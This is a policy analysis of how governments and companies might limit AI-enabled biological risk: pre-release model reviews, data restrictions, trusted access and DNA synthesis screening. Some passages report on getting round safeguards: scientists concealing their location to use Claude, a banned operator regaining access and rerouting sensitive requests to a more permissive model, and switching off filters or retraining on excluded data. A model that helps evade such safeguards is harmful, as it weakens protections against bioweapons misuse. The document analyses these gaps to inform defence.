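Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms can help developers but cannot replace government reviewers, because the firms lack the capacity and the security clearances. Clearances matter in biology, where testers may need to compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons. But the NSA specialises in communications and computers, so it would probably need biologists from other agencies. The bill does direct the Commerce Department to write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and other officials.

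The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would rely more on independent organisations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new Commerce Department official could license outside bodies to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Unlike a review tied to the launch date, this power could be used before a dangerous model was ready for release.

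The bill would also require companies to publish safety information and report incidents. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the package it came from would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by late November Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

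The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, which may help such proposals from January 2027, but Trump could veto them. A mandatory review could also be challenged in court, because the First Amendment makes American judges wary of rules that require permission before publication, though it is not settled whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech.

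### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and it has no legal power to stop a launch. Its main advantage over CAISI, its American counterpart, is its larger budget. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies about $80 million a year for the latter. Well-funded voluntary review may reveal more about a model than mandatory review that runs out of time, as long as companies keep cooperating.

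The European Union relies more on developers to test their own models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, names biological weapons among the risks to assess. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The office does not have to approve the report first, but under the Act, the European Commission can demand changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines.

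The EU rules leave a large gap in biology. They cover general-purpose models, so they probably don't apply to a specialised tool that only predicts proteins or writes genomes. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A university could therefore publish a powerful biological design tool without submitting anything to the AI Office.

China's 2023 rules require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The accompanying technical standard concentrates on political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. A model should, for example, refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought not to answer. These checks show that a government can make approval a condition of launching a chatbot,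 but a model could pass them and still give expert help with a dangerous virus. The rules do not cover research that a developer does not release to the public in China.

| System | Models covered | Review before release | If officials object |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2026 | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Voluntary, up to 30 days | The framework gives no power to block the release |
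| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Foundation models that regulations would define | Mandatory, 30 days with a possible 30 more | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Voluntary | The institute can advise |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers test and report | The Commission can restrict or recall the model and impose fines |
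| China's 2023 rules | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Mandatory assessment and registration | The service cannot lawfully launch |

### What review does to a race

A voluntary review may slow only the companies that submit to it, much as a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that know little about the framework may also stay out.

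The delay can be small, though, when testing runs alongside other work, and companies may benefit from taking part. The June order lets them work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get a model early. A company might also submit a model to avoid an unexpected suspension like Fable 5's. These incentives could persuade large American developers, but they would matter less to a university group or a foreign start-up that planned to publish its weights.

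A mandatory rule treats competitors more equally. If every company loses 30 days, the leader keeps the same lead, and no company falls behind because it agreed to testing. In the basic race model, this leaves the leader's margin for safety unchanged. The rule doesn't by itself make companies more careful, because they could all still skip precautions before submitting their models.

A review gives companies a reason to do safety work if skipping it makes a model more likely to fail. Suppose a company can save 14 days by skipping some safety work, but this raises the chance that its model fails the review from 10 to 60 percent, and a failure delays release by another 30 days. Skipping the work then adds an expected 0.5 × 30 = 15 days of delay and saves 14, so the company would release slightly sooner on average by doing the work.

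If the tests are less accurate, skipping the work might raise the chance of failure only from 10 to 35 percent. The expected added delay then falls to 7.5 days, and companies again save time by cutting corners. This is a particular problem in biology, where quick tests are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. A longer delay after a failure would restore the incentive to do the work, but it would also punish companies whose safe models failed by mistake.

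Trump's objection in May was about foreign rivals. An American rule does not bind a Chinese developer, so it could shrink the American lead without keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation. If open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, as Epoch AI estimates for general capability, delaying every American release by 90 days would use up about three-quarters of that gap, and a full 30-day delay would use up about a quarter.

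If developers continue their research while officials test the finished model, each release comes 30 days later than it otherwise would, so the American lead shrinks by 30 days once rather than with every new model. Companies can also use the new model internally during the review. Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones while complying with China's own rules, which suggests that review before release need not cripple an industry. But nobody knows how fast those companies would have moved without the rules, and China's content checks may take less time than a serious biology review.

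A country can also apply its rule to foreign companies that sell to its citizens. This would remove some of those companies' advantage, but it would do little about open weights that anyone can download from abroad. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from American government devices, but private users could still run them. A national review can protect the public from foreign open-weight models only while foreign developers remain behind or agree to hold back similar capabilities.

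### Secret rules and fair competition

Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the American framework are the large ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out. This gives the large companies an advantage because they can design their tests and release schedules around the rules, while a smaller rival has to guess whether it needs a review at all. The developers left out include those who publish open weights, who have the most difficulty correcting errors found after release.

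Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a safety decision from a political one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that outsiders cannot rule out cronyism when a model passes or political hostility when one fails. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A company that believes connections matter more than safety will spend its money on lobbyists rather than on making its models safer.

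Lawyers have questioned how voluntary such a system can be. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials could use early access to extract concessions from developers. An informal demand can be harder to resist than a legal one because the company has no written decision to challenge in court. No public evidence has yet shown that officials have used the reviews this way.

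In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's institute could lose early access to American models, which would remove a second opinion from a better-funded group of testers. Allied countries would also find it harder to recognise one another's results, so a company might have to go through several separate reviews.

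The government has a good reason to keep some of the process secret. Publishing a hacking test or detailed questions about viruses would help companies train their models to pass, and might help attackers. These risks justify hiding the questions and the most sensitive answers, but they don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the names of the agencies that run the tests. Officials could also disclose whether they tested a model for biological risks, how long they had, and whether the developer made the changes they asked for.

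## Restricting papers, data and access to models

A government that tests a model has to decide which findings to keep private. Scientists face a similar decision about their papers, as do developers about their training data and models. Withholding any of these protects the public only until someone else supplies an equivalent, so how long the protection lasts depends largely on what rivals do. Scientists dealt with this problem twice before modern AI, in nuclear physics and in bird flu research.

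### Fission papers in 1939 and 1940

By early 1939, physicists had learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. He feared that Germany would build one first. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was also looking for these neutrons, and raised the idea of keeping the results private.

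Two groups at Columbia University, one of them Szilard's, found the neutrons in March and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Joliot's team published its own first result that month. In April it refused another request not to publish, replying that it was too late because the American press had already reported related work. The Columbia groups then released their papers, and on 22 April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split produced. Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

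Joliot had little to gain by waiting. Szilard could not promise that every other laboratory would stay silent, and if one of them published, the French team would lose the credit without having kept anything secret. A single group can make a discovery public even if all the others think publication is dangerous. If each group that makes the discovery has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that it stays secret with n groups is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 percent for two groups, 59 percent for five and 12 percent for twenty.

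The second attempt, in 1940, did much better. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee through the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Journal editors sent it papers on uranium, and it asked researchers to delay publishing the sensitive ones. By then Europe was at war. Germany occupied much of France that summer, and two of Joliot's main colleagues took their research to Britain, where scientists also wanted secrecy. Most of the leading groups outside Germany were therefore on the same side.

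Authors who delayed publication also gave up less than Joliot would have, because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and a physicist could still prove who had been first. Louis Turner's paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium reached *Physical Review* in May 1940 and appeared in 1946 with its original date.

Secrecy had limits even then. German scientists had already read the 1939 papers, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

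### Bird flu and the rules for dual-use research

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board feared an attacker could use those details to start a pandemic.

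The board wanted public-health researchers to receive the missing details privately, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. American rules on exports and public records also made selective sharing difficult. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay.

The board reversed itself in March after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. It now judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that they could help countries watch for dangerous changes in natural viruses. It also noted that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely. Both papers appeared within three months.

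Secrecy was harder with two groups, because cutting one paper would have achieved little if the other had appeared in full. The case for a long delay was also weaker, since a third laboratory could probably reach a result that two had reached separately. Yet unlike the rivals of 1939, these groups did not rush to publish. Both journals waited, and in January Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. The pause lasted about a year, and neither laboratory could use it to get ahead. Both groups also had American government funding, which gave officials influence over them that Szilard never had over Joliot.

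The dispute led to rules that apply before publication. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Under a newer US policy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, officials and institutions must assess a project's risk before the government awards any money. They consider its possible consequences instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens. Laboratories can then learn the limits before they spend years on work they can't publish.

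In *Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI*, published in *Nature*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research take account of new technologies, including AI. According to Homeland Security News Wire, they also want such policies to acknowledge that genetically modifying viruses benefits society.

AI changes what a reviewer has to look for. The 2011 dispute was about methods that a skilled reader could follow. A human reader might learn very little from a table of measurements, but a developer could combine it with a hundred similar tables to train a model that predicts which changes make a virus more dangerous. Reviewers would miss this risk if they only considered whether the written paper was hazardous. Rules tied to public funding would not cover a company that pays for its own experiments.

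### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing the relevant data before training. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. They kept phage genomes in the data, so researchers could still use Evo models to design new phage genomes.

The exclusion had a measurable effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein-design model, likewise did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Exclusion is attractive for an open-weight model because every copy starts with the same gap, whereas anyone who runs a copy can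 switch off an outside filter. But later research found that further training on the missing kind of data can restore some of the lost ability.

A model trained on little data about human viruses is also less useful to people who design vaccines. A rival that keeps the data can offer them a better product, so the developer that excludes it loses customers. Each developer also has to decide alone which data to exclude. According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that no expert-backed framework identifies which biological datasets pose a meaningful risk.

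### Sorting data by risk

Pannu and eleven other researchers proposed such a framework in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026). The first author, Doni Bloomfield, is a law professor at Fordham University. Another author, the virologist Michael Imperiale, stresses how hard it is to produce a working virus, so the idea appeals to more than the people most alarmed about AI.

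The detailed version, in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
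| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the specific use |
| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their programs on the data and remove only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY to study patient records. A biological version would need far more computing power to train models, and users could not remove the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

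The scheme applies only to new data. Everything already in public archives would stay there because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. More than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal for controls after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They did not endorse these five levels, although Axios reports that they endorsed the framework.

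Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. A laboratory head would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. They criticise existing American policies for making scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a test they consider too vague. But their own definitions of the classification levels use the same phrase, so the Board would need to do a lot of work before two laboratories were likely to classify the same dataset alike.

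The levels also rest on the assumption that a genome's effects are hard for models to predict from its sequence alone. They therefore place the tightest limits on functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or its proteins do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If models keep improving at this, the large public sequence archives will matter more and the restricted measurements less.

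The scheme would be hardest to apply during an outbreak. The paper proposes lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing can save many lives. Someone would have to decide within days, before the scale of the outbreak was clear, and any data released would stay public afterwards.

Data may be easier to control than models. A start-up can rent computers and download code, but new measurements on dangerous viruses require specialised laboratories and trained staff. If only a few laboratories produce a certain kind of data, a rule restricting it needs to cover only those laboratories. Such a rule could also make open-weight models trained without that data safer to release, since the missing data would be harder to get and add later.

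Competition between states, however, discourages governments from restricting data. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets to speed up discoveries. A government with that goal has a reason to keep the list of restricted data short.

### Who gets trusted access

Developers can also control who uses a finished model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted-access programmes, and they admit institutions more readily than individuals. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI looks for good governance and safety oversight, a secure system that only approved staff can enter, and research with a clear public benefit.

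Approval doesn't give users access to everything. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology, includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires a separate review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, which makes sense because it has checked them less thoroughly.

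A separate programme relaxes limits on OpenAI's general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to describe its research, name someone responsible for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The insider-threat requirement is sensible, because vetting an institution does little to identify one dissatisfied employee.

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 has safeguards suited to specialists and is available only through trusted access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company is working with the US government to set up access for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants.

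None of these programmes covers biological design tools from universities. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello (Nuclear Threat Initiative, January 2026), proposes matching access to the risk of each tool. A small academic group could publish a harmless tool openly and restrict only a risky one. The group would still need staff to check applicants, which a laboratory of five people may not have.

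### Scientists who concealed their countries

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, but scientists there have used it anyway. They hid their location in all five cases of possible weapons-related research that the company disrupted, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Some worked on viruses and others on toxins. Several had links to state programmes, and one project was to take place at a military research institute.

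Anthropic closed the accounts but did not claim that the scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims. The toxin projects, for example, were largely presented as searches for new medicines. Outsiders cannot judge the cases because the company also withheld most of the scientific details.

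The safeguards worked better for viruses than for toxins. In one case they confined a researcher planning high-risk virus experiments to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimated that Claude gave only limited help. The toxin research went ahead mostly unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, and the people in these cases were professionals studying new compounds.

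Enforcement was also temporary. One operator, whose service supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists, regained access within days of a ban and sent sensitive requests to a more permissive competitor of Anthropic. The scientists could therefore continue their work despite Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer frontier capabilities in biology, because a filter can't detect a user's intent. The cases show that filters are insufficient, but not that trusted access is the only safe option. Some of the scientists had the backing of credible institutions, so a vetting programme might have approved similar people in a permitted country. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells the restricted model.

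### What restriction costs

Scientists can't check a result if they can't use the model or data behind it. The biologists who objected to the AlphaFold 3 paper had this problem. Similarly, a referee whose university wasn't approved to use a restricted model would have to take a discovery made with it on trust. Trusted research environments can reduce this problem if they admit referees, and some already keep a public log of every analysis that users run.

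Restrictions can also exclude people who work on defences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply for access and 10 of them are dangerous. A check that rejects 90 percent of the dangerous applicants and 5 percent of the others would turn away nine dangerous people and about 500 legitimate scientists. That could be a good trade-off if one of the nine might have caused a pandemic, but a poor one if all nine could get similar help elsewhere.

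Companies can reduce this drawback by seeking out defenders. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI is offering to sponsor access for vetted developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness. Google DeepMind plans to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models through the United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab, according to the Hindustan Times.

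Researchers in poorer countries have fewer such routes. GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States from April until 11 September 2026, and OpenAI's separate plan for academic laboratories still accepts only American universities. The *Science* article calls on governments to ensure that biosecurity rules do not exclude less wealthy institutions and nations. Wealthier countries would also benefit from this, because new diseases often appear in countries with few research laboratories. Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples in 2007, after complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. Governments may similarly stop their scientists from sending data to a secure system that those scientists can't access.

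Trusted access also gives a few companies considerable power over biology. OpenAI's terms let it suspend a customer at its "sole discretion" without a refund, and change the terms by giving notice. Anthropic now does its own biological research, so it may have to decide whether to admit a laboratory that competes with it. Applicants also have to tell the company what they plan to work on. Nothing suggests that either company has abused this position, but a rejected scientist has no independent body to appeal to. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would provide one for data, and a similar arrangement could cover models.

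A person's country is a poor indicator of whether they are dangerous, and restricting access by country can increase suspicion between states. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A chemist in an unsupported country who wants help with a harmless experiment has to hide their location, which then looks like evidence of a bad motive. Companies also can't apply such rules precisely. When the US government told Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals, the company shut out everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

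From the excluded government's perspective, an American company denies its scientists access, studies the requests of those who do get in, and passes findings to the authorities. These practices may be justified, but they give the government good reason to pay for a domestic model, which could have weaker safeguards and which foreign investigators could not monitor.

### What a single actor can do

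A company can start trusted access on its own. It can keep its best customers, because vetted drug companies can still pay for the full model. Trusted access also gives the company time to notice and close suspicious accounts. But it protects the public only while rivals' models are less useful to an attacker or are similarly restricted. The operator who turned to a more permissive competitor didn't need to defeat Anthropic's safeguards for every request.

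A single developer can also avoid creating a dangerous model by leaving hazardous data out of training, and it will lose little business if its customers do not work on human viruses. If the model is open-weight, this protection will last only if outsiders can't easily get the missing data, which depends on the laboratories and archives that hold it. If customers need a model trained on that data, a developer that leaves it out alone will lose business to competitors that include it, so a rule for all developers would be easier to sustain.

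For papers and new data, the number of groups close to the same result matters most. A laboratory that is years ahead can keep a dangerous finding private by itself, but once a second group is close, the laboratory needs that group's agreement to withhold it, as Szilard needed Joliot's. Groups agree more easily if nobody loses credit. A data board could follow the example of journals in 1940 by giving each restricted dataset a dated public record, so that scientists could prove they were first without releasing the data.

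A country can slow the spread of its laboratories' data by imposing the data levels on them. This would help even if no other country followed, because hazardous measurements are expensive to repeat. But a file posted online in one country is available in all the others, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

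## DNA screening, defensive research and agreements between rivals

Restrictions on papers, data and models lose their value once a rival supplies the same information. But someone with a dangerous design still has to make it physically, which often means buying custom DNA. Synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check orders and customers, works the same way whichever company's model produced the design, so competition between AI developers does not undermine it.

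### How a supplier screens an order

To order DNA online, a scientist sends the supplier a sequence, the string of letters that describes the molecule. The supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches and the customer looks genuine, the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. They fill the order, hold it until they know more, or refuse it.

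The customer check matters because a match doesn't show why the customer wants the DNA, and a vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, this check is harder than comparing sequences. Software can do the comparison, but someone has to decide whether a little-known company is what it claims to be.

Screening is unreliable. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered material that should have raised questions, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. Regulators want software that assesses what a sequence does, because AI can produce designs that look unlike anything in a database.

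### Why DNA suppliers bear the cost

Screening requires almost nothing of an AI developer, which doesn't have to retrain a model, delay a release or refuse a customer. Drug companies that use the model might wait a little longer for their DNA, but their projects take years. The DNA supplier pays for the software and staff, and sometimes turns away a sale. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors who skip screening "may win the order".

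Suppose a DNA supplier earns $20 on each order and screening an order costs $5. If its rivals don't screen, it can accept a profit of $15 or raise its price and lose customers. If a law makes every supplier screen, they can all raise their prices by about $5 without losing orders to a less careful competitor. Careful AI companies have a similar problem, but a DNA supplier that cheats gains only some extra sales, while an AI company that cheats might gain the lead in a very large market.

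ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that each £1 spent on screening in the United Kingdom averts £3.50 in losses. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Even if it is right, suppliers pay for screening while the public gets the benefit, so suppliers will screen too little if governments leave the decision to them.

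ChinaTalk doubts that the burden is serious, since firms with roughly 80 percent of global synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. Yet Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be right if a few large firms do most of the business. Large suppliers can spread the cost over many orders and have reputations to protect, while small ones may gain more by skipping the checks. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so the number of such suppliers matters more for security than their share of capacity.

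Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out Sentinel Bio's biosecurity targets for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would have about a 72 percent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of recognising an attacker's order. An attacker who knew which suppliers to use would be much more likely to succeed, so Monrad and colleagues also want governments and companies not to disclose which suppliers are lax. This is hard to combine with certification, because a public list of approved suppliers also shows which suppliers are missing.

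### The executives' letter of June 2026

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed an open letter supporting mandatory DNA screening in the United States. Semafor points out that the three had publicly disagreed on numerous issues. The letter, which appears in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls for checks on DNA orders and on the machines that make DNA. It also asks suppliers to keep sales records so that investigators could trace a threat that screening missed. The signatories accepted that the evidence about present danger from AI is "genuinely mixed", but argued that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI.

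The letter placed very little burden on the AI executives, since other companies would do the screening. It could also help them, because a government that trusts DNA screening may be less eager to restrict their models. These are reasons not to read the letter as a sign that the three would accept limits on their own products, but they also explain why rivals could agree on it.

The support of DNA manufacturers is better evidence that the industry could accept a mandate, since they would pay for it. A post with the same title by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, lists leaders of American manufacturers among the signatories (FAI, 2026). The manufacturers may also have commercial motives. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that large suppliers can comply more easily than small ones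 and could use regulation to entrench themselves. They suggest public technical standards and a larger market for outside screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own systems.

### The American rules of November 2026

The US government first published guidance on DNA screening in 2010, but suppliers did not have to follow it. In 2024 the Biden administration required scientists with federal research grants to buy from suppliers that met its screening standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a two-stage plan. From April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. In October 2026 the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would also have to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from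 a listed organism.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the federal framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that a new version would come, and that version came 15 months late. On 2 October 2026 Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned that the stricter standard was due in 11 days and that officials had still not issued the promised guidance. Suppliers that had prepared for the old rules risked having spent money on requirements the government was about to discard.

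The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

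The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let scientists make DNA in their own laboratories. New machines must not run a job unless verified screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Since one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, universities have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

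Under the new policy, NIST will also test suppliers and their software instead of relying on companies to vouch for themselves. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by *Science*. Endy also doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, so a budget cut could leave the strict rule unenforced.

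The largest gap is private research. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to bring it under the rules, and an estimated 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. The November policy encourages suppliers to screen every order, but doesn't require it. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to spend the money.

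Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out other limits in the same Chinese article. The policy applies to new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those already in laboratories. It has no force outside the United States and does not cover ways of altering an organism that don't involve ordering DNA. She still thinks screening is necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

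Congress could close the gap for private research. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says the bill would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever paid for the research, and would set up a place at NIST for testing new biosecurity tools. A bipartisan House bill on DNA synthesis security was introduced on 31 August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

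NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass them early in 2027. Under NTI's proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. A law would be harder to reverse than a White House policy, which a later president can rewrite, as the fate of the 2024 framework showed.

### Suppliers in other countries

An American screening mandate could also affect foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. If every supplier that sells to them had to screen, those abroad would probably have to comply too, and the rule might reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate assumes a law covering the whole American market, so the November policy will have a smaller effect.

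| Place | Screening rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| European Union | Suppliers must screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary, published in 2024 |
| New Zealand | Suppliers must screen | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
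| China | No mandatory national rule | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a presentation from Tianjin University, values the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about 13 percent of the worldwide total of 7.16 billion. The measures differ, since a national market can mean what customers in a country buy rather than what its suppliers sell. Together, though, they suggest that many Chinese suppliers are small, and voluntary schemes tend to miss small suppliers.

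China's existing law is general. Article 8 of the *Biosecurity Law* (2024), in a machine translation, forbids any organisation or person to endanger biosecurity. According to ChinaTalk, a few other sections could be read as calling for screening. Large suppliers including BGI, GenScript and Tsingke belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to check orders and customers.

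China also has its own reasons to go further. In ChinaTalk's assessment, the country's leading AI models do about as well as Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have weaker safeguards, and Chinese developers release more of them as open-weight models. Because the government can't control what people do with downloaded models, it has more reason to control DNA purchases.

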